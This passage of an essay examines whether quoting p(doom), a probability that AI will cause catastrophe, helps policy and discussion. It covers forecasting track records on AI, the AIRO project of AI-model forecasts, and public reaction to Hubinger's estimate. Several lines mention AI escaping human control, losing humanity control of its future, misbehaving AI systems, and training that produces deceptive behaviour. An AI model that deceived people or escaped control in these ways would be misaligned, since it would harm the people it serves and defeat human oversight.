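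A government may find the reasons behind a probability more useful than the number itself. Chugg and Masrani quote the forecaster Michael Story, who reports that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, said some of the most useful material he circulated was qualitative explanation, not forecasts. Officials facing a new disease want to know how it spreads and what would stop it.

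### A direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in August 2024 with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event has no clear reference class. Her main comparison is nuclear escalation. Governments have only one wartime use of nuclear weapons and some close calls to go on, but they still have to ask how the odds would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

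She also shows what a public forecast can add to the news. In December 2021, while Foreign Policy was reporting that Moscow probably wouldn't attack Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate was 45% in late January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This example is a good case for forecasting, but users could watch troops gathering at the border, and they knew within weeks who had been right.

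In her example about AI, which is more relevant to p(doom), one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would only go up to 10.2%. Comparing their numbers shows that they disagree about the next few years as well as about extinction.

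The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure of one in a million. (Hickman calls the increase tenfold, but it is thousandfold.) The inconsistency rather helps Hickman's case for stating probabilities, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more concerned".

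Hickman wants forecasters to build a reputation on nearer-term questions too, so that people can discount those who keep being surprised by AI progress. She concedes that the details of who has which p(doom) matter less to policymakers than the precursors of a catastrophe and how much risk they are willing to accept.

### Whether anything could correct a p(doom)

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could check this against the next year's records. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) contrasts Graunt's figure with a p(doom) of 30%. The forecaster can point to the other 70% if AI goes well and to the 30% if it goes badly, so no outcome would show that the number was wrong. The institute concludes that the number describes only the speaker's state of mind.

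One outcome can't refute a 17% chance of impeachment either. The Cosmos Institute accepts this, but says the 17% is useful because the same forecaster has given 17% to hundreds of other events. Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, and superforecasters became well calibrated on short-term questions with many similar past events.

It goes too far in saying that internal consistency is the only constraint on a p(doom), and in implying that this constraint is weak. The worried person in Hickman's example sees an 80% chance of a cyberattack that would raise their p(doom) from 10% to 10.2%. To be consistent, they must lower it to 9.2% if the cyberattack never comes. Once someone has said what evidence would change their p(doom), that evidence can change it, though the size of each change is still a matter of judgment. The institute wants researchers to make testable claims,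 for example that a certain kind of training produces deceptive behaviour. Hickman would presumably welcome these, but she and the institute disagree about whether anyone should then combine them into one number.

The institute also draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, including subjective ones. Before giving a probability to extinction by AI, a person has to decide whether to treat it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or a change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different figure, and the person still has to choose one even if the figure is only a personal belief. Forecasters face the same problem with impeachments and invasions and still do well, but they can learn over time which comparisons work for those events, which they can't do for extinction.

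In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they understand too little to do so. Bayesians reply that a person can always state a degree of belief, so the distinction disappears. The institute answers that stating a number helps only if feedback can then test it. It objects to "shmrobability" for a similar reason. It argues that people should stop putting the number into expected-value calculations if it's a rough heuristic, and should hold it to the standards of a serious policy input if they use it as one.

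Defenders of p(doom) can reply that governments have to decide whether to act anyway, and that doing nothing also depends on a judgment about the risk. Suppose a law would cost a country of 100 million people $100 billion and cut its risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each life at $10 million, extinction would cost it $1,000 trillion, and the law is worth passing if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the law as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that, or as if the law would cut it by less than a tenth.

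So the reply is correct, but it doesn't require a precise p(doom). This government needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.1%, and it can treat 1% and 20% alike. It may also have reasons that don't depend on the odds, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about restricting freedom. The Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability of the next one, by funding several approaches, preferring cheap and reversible measures, and demanding results before they spend more. These are sensible rules for acting under uncertainty, but deciding that pandemics deserve more money than alien invasions still takes at least a rough view of the odds.

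### How forecasters have done on AI

Alexander's argument from good forecasters would be stronger if skill at forecasting politics carried over to AI. The XPT offers a test, since 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

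The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

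Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about long-term risk.

This is awkward for Alexander, because people with excellent records on world politics did poorly on AI, the subject where he most wants to use probabilities like theirs. The four AI questions all depended on how fast language models would improve, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. The poor forecasts support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a record on elections doesn't show skill at forecasting AI. But they also remove a reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor credit superforecasters' methods with success in geopolitics, and suspect that AI researchers' belief in AI's power inflates their estimates. On these four questions, the people who believed more in AI's power were closer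 to the truth. That doesn't make their 3% estimate for extinction right, since a person can correctly predict that an AI system will win a gold medal and still misjudge whether it will kill people.

Later results follow the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

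Alexander now calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), meaning a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

A good record of forecasting AI may not make someone's p(doom) reliable. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was right about most of the technology, including chatbots that became agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected AI propaganda to surge and the internet to split along ideological lines. A p(doom) requires both kinds of forecast, because it depends partly on whether governments and companies act in time.

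### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects weekly forecasts from AI models. Each model searches the web and gives probabilities with a short rationale. The first edition used four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, reports a median forecast of a 0.47% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030, and 6% by 2050. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's panel of human experts had given 2% a few months earlier.

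AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, though the margin was far from statistically significant. But the models have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. And because they can read people's published p(doom)s while researching their own, their estimate of 6% is hardly independent evidence.

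The more useful part of AIRO may be its forecasts of smaller harms, such as cyber incidents or misbehaving AI systems that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. People will be able to check whether these harms happen, and, as Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)*, they might reveal something about larger risks. If the models prove well calibrated on such losses, they will have a track record on harm from AI, which no forecaster has now, though only for losses far smaller than 800 million deaths.

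AIRO's models also make conditional forecasts. Their estimate of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI would improve faster than forecast over the next six months. The institute has begun to make forecasts conditional on policies, and these are closer to what a legislator needs than a p(doom). According to Alexander, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago, and experts think they still trail the best superforecasters.

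Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If governments passed strict AI laws mainly after a disaster, catastrophe would be more likely in the worlds with strict laws even if the laws helped. The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test whether AI models can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

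## Whether quoting a number helps or harms discussion

Some critics of p(doom) accept subjective probabilities and think AI may well kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of them, though people closely associate the term with him. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he objects to it. He had spent two decades telling people around him to stop swapping "AI timelines" (guesses about when advanced AI will arrive) at parties, and he complained that they had now taken up p(doom) instead.

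Yudkowsky gave five reasons against quoting a number. The risk depends on what people do, so a useful figure has to be conditional on some action. People with the same number can have completely different ideas about what would go wrong. Forcing a rough intuition into a number may damage the thinking behind it, so he doesn't do it. Most people have no training in calibration and can't give a meaningful figure. In practice, the number works like an astrological sign, which doesn't help anyone think calmly about the factual questions.

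The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda has refused to give a p(doom). He told an interviewer that he had little confidence in any figure he could give, and that asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about weak evidence. Most of Yudkowsky's objections, however, would apply even to a correct figure.

### Two people who both say 20%

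People who quote a p(doom) often disagree about what "doom" means. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings, including that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that if somebody builds superintelligence, everyone dies shortly afterward. Some people expect AI to kill nearly everyone but give a p(doom) near zero, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive.

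Suppose Ana and Ben both give a p(doom) of 20%. Ana means the chance, all things considered, that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036. Ben means the chance that humanity will permanently lose control of its future this century if somebody builds superintelligence. He thinks there is a 50% chance that anybody will build it this century. He also thinks that a quarter of such losses of control would end in extinction, and that a fifth of those extinctions would happen by the end of 2036. His answer to Ana's question is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.5%, which is a fortieth of hers.

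People who expect the same outcome can also give very different numbers. In an example from a comment on the same post, Alice and Bob both think humanity will very likely lose control without dying out. Alice counts this as doom and says 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and says 5%. Alice therefore concludes that he expects things to go well.

Defenders of the term reply that people can simply define it when they ask or answer the question, and that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer. But listeners know that "worried" is vague, while 20% sounds precise enough that they may not ask what it means. A good definition does help. One participant in the XPT, which defined extinction exactly, found it frustrating to argue about the number but learned that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century. (The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that timing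 explained only some of the gap.)

The LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's thread recommends at least giving separate figures for the overall risk and for the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they can build it, so the second figure could greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people to quote that figure as the overall risk.

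### What a rough answer can reveal

Liron Shapira regularly asks guests on his podcast, Doom Debates, for their p(doom). He grants that if most people put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, so he thinks the answer gives about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no, and that this bit is important. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose figure was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose figure was below 0.1%. Shapira thinks these numbers largely explain why they disagreed about policy.

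Different p(doom) numbers could lead people to different policy positions. Tegmark and Ball would disagree about a law that is justified only if the risk is above 0.1%, while people who put the risk at 30% and 70% would both support it. But the debate doesn't show that the numbers came before the policy views. Someone who distrusts regulation may settle on a low figure because it fits that view, and someone who campaigns for regulation may settle on a high one for the same reason. The number would then be closer to the astrological sign to which Yudkowsky compared p(doom).

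Another defence, *In partial defence of p(doom)*, describes how its author uses the question with people who work at AI companies. An answer below 1% suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments, while an answer of 80% suggests a discussion of what someone in that job ought to do. Either way, asking "why?" next can move the conversation on to reasons. The author, whose own figure is about 80%, admits that the number isn't very useful between two people who already know the basics.

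The same post says that someone who answers below 1% may be "dumb in some ways", which is unlikely to encourage discussion. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread dislikes p(doom) partly because people with high figures often say that those with low figures should be ignored, and vice versa.

Asking for a number can also draw out views that people are too polite to volunteer. Some AI safety researchers seem cheerful and never mention how bad they think things are. If asked how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist might say the same about climate change. When asked for their p(doom), they usually say they expect to die because of AI, even if they complain about the question first.

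Once people know each other's figures, they may count the same evidence twice. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, for example, would be over 50% without his allowance for other experts' views. If nine colleagues each arrive at 10% on their own, adding an independent 50% brings the average to 14%, but adding an adjusted 15% brings it to only 10.5%. The adjustment may make Hinton's own forecast more accurate, but it removes most of what he could have added to the average. People also copy opinions expressed in words, as the partial defence points out. Organisers can reduce the problem by collecting estimates before anyone confers, as the XPT did.

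Some critics would rather ask how the evidence has changed someone's mind. A lifelong pessimist might start at 99% and drop to 90% after reading about a promising safety technique. The odds of doom have then fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, so the pessimist has found evidence that favours survival by a factor of 11, even though 90% still sounds like bad news. A reader once traced the fashion for p(doom) to Yudkowsky's April Fools' post "Death with Dignity", which measured progress by the logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his reply, saying that the post was about changing the odds and never gave an absolute number.

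### Forecasting something people can change

Giving a p(doom) can make it sound as if the speaker has no influence over the future. Critics call this fatalistic and point out that a forecast can affect the outcome. If a husband tells his wife there's an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, the chance may go up. Similarly, a company leader who predicts that competitors won't slow down gives them a reason not to. A low figure can mislead too. Some people think racing ahead would be extremely dangerous but give a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to be careful. Listeners may conclude that there's no need for care.

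Defenders of p(doom) numbers answer that people can sensibly forecast things they influence, such as whether their own side will win a war. They add that hardly anyone can change the risk from AI by more than a tiny amount, so most people's choices barely affect their estimates. This is a good reply for most people, but not for those in charge. When Dario Amodei says 25%, his figure depends partly on what Anthropic will do, and listeners can't tell how much.

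One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread mostly uses conditional estimates, such as the probability that AI takes over given how hard it is to control and what precautions people take, but thinks it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate when discussing takeover risk. The commenter sees no good argument that numbers make it harder to think, since they are clear and people can check them against each other. Another commenter replied that a probability only summarises someone's thoughts, and that calculating with it is like rearranging the last sentence of an essay. But a calculation can show that two beliefs are inconsistent, as it did with Molly Hickman's imaginary sceptic.

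### Percentages and odds

There is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about untrained people. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in X in a "1-in-X chance" of each event. This time it first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. These were the median answers:

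| Form of the answer | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The typical respondent's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 600,000 times lower in the second survey than in the first. It fell from 6,000 times the likelihood of the example, death by lightning, to a hundredth of it.

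The probable cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. People usually see percentages for events with chances between 5% and 95%, such as election results, and odds for much less likely events, such as winning the lottery. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. A reader suggested separating the two effects by repeating the "1 in X" question with more likely events as examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

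The median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the survey that used percentages, and 50% in the survey that used odds. People may have had a fairly stable view of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but almost no view of how likely extinction is.

The institute's staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, reasoning that most of the experts had already formed a view and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter a great deal. If the change of format lowered the AI experts' median a thousandfold, it would fall from 3% to 0.003%.

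### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead to name the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that, in their view, would prevent extinction. His question addresses two of his objections, since the answer is about what people should do and usually shows how the speaker thinks AI works. A listener learns much more from one commenter's answer than from "90%". The commenter would want the United States and China to enforce a permanent worldwide halt if human-level AI required far larger models than today's, but thought there might be no policy that would work if a training run costing less than $50 million were enough.

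Other commenters found the question hard to interpret. It is unclear whether the policy is meant for American regulators, the countries in a treaty or the leading AI companies. The question is limited to a single policy, when several partial ones might work better together, though a package could count as one. It is also limited to the minimum policy, and one commenter saw no virtue in doing the minimum to prevent extinction.

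The word "prevent" is a bigger problem. Hardly any policy would reduce the risk to zero, so people have to decide whether 10% or 1% is low enough. One commenter compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Another thought this was too fussy, because when someone says a door needs a new hinge, nobody objects that the hinge will only probably fix it. But people can judge a hinge from their experience of fixing doors, and they have no such experience with superintelligence.

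One reader took the question to mean keeping the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that brought the risk down to 50%. These targets could require very different policies, so the question is unclear without a probability. Someone's estimates with and without a particular policy would be more informative than a single p(doom), though they take longer to give.

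### How the public heard "more than 10%"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Without giving a probability, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that many executives express fear in private but tone down their language in the press.

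Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes the sentence that made the headlines: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's posts had reached 100 million people by the time Fortune published *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views on 13 September.

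Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) turned "more than 10%" into 10% in its headline, and its summary added "without proper safeguards", which wasn't in Hubinger's sentence. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) left the ten-year limit out of its headline. paddo, perhaps confusing the estimate with Coxon's post, wrote "this decade" instead of "within the next decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Hubinger's sentence gave a clear event and time span and still changed this much in a week, so a bare "20%" is unlikely to keep its intended meaning.

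The tone also changed. The page title of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) used the word "admits" for a senior official's statement of the risk, as if Hubinger had revealed a measurement. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. It explained that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but the public hears a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The public's reading seems fair, since Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Even if he only meant that he was very unsure, few people would board a plane whose safety was that uncertain.

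Some technologists thought Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, shouldn't have given a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people assume a percentage from someone in his position is an expert estimate based on evidence, when it is mostly judgment. Gold thinks it is reasonable to warn people about AI and explain what could go wrong, but "wildly irresponsible" to add a made-up probability. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, recalls a prank from his student days, when he and some friends announced that a computer virus was spreading through a crowded lab. People screamed and pulled out cables, and the pranksters couldn't calm them down. Unlike Hubinger, who was saying what he believed, Cantrill knew his warning was false.

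Coxon had already done roughly what Gold recommends, and his warning still alarmed many people without a number. Axios reported that Hubinger's reply made the story bigger, but the reply also came from someone who still worked at Anthropic and said the company had no plan. So nobody can tell how much of the alarm was due to the 10% figure. Without that figure, readers would have had to guess whether "could kill all humans" meant one chance in a million or one in two.

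Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says it relies on the speaker's reputation rather than data. She worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud, and helps the people who profit from them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that AI companies' warnings are a marketing trick. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate or rule out that the coverage is crowding out other problems. The percentages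 help Alexander because they let him compare people inside and outside the companies.

The best defence of Hubinger is that the public should know what the people building AI believe about it. Stanciuc praises him for being honest instead of pretending that the problem is under control. The public can learn a lot from his 10% about how the person leading Anthropic's alignment research sees the company's work, even if it may learn little about the real risk. If Coxon is right that executives soften their views in public, a rule against giving numbers would make it easier for them to do so.

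Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom)s is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. He says people often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and that even accurate ones may not help with decisions. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government couldn't tell from an accurate p(doom) whether to worry more about terrorists using AI to make a virus or about AI escaping human control.

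A frightening number can also discourage people from looking into the arguments. Gowers, the mathematician on the advisory panel of an AI safety institute, long avoided reading about extinction risk because he was afraid of what he might feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He started to study the arguments only when he agreed to join the panel.
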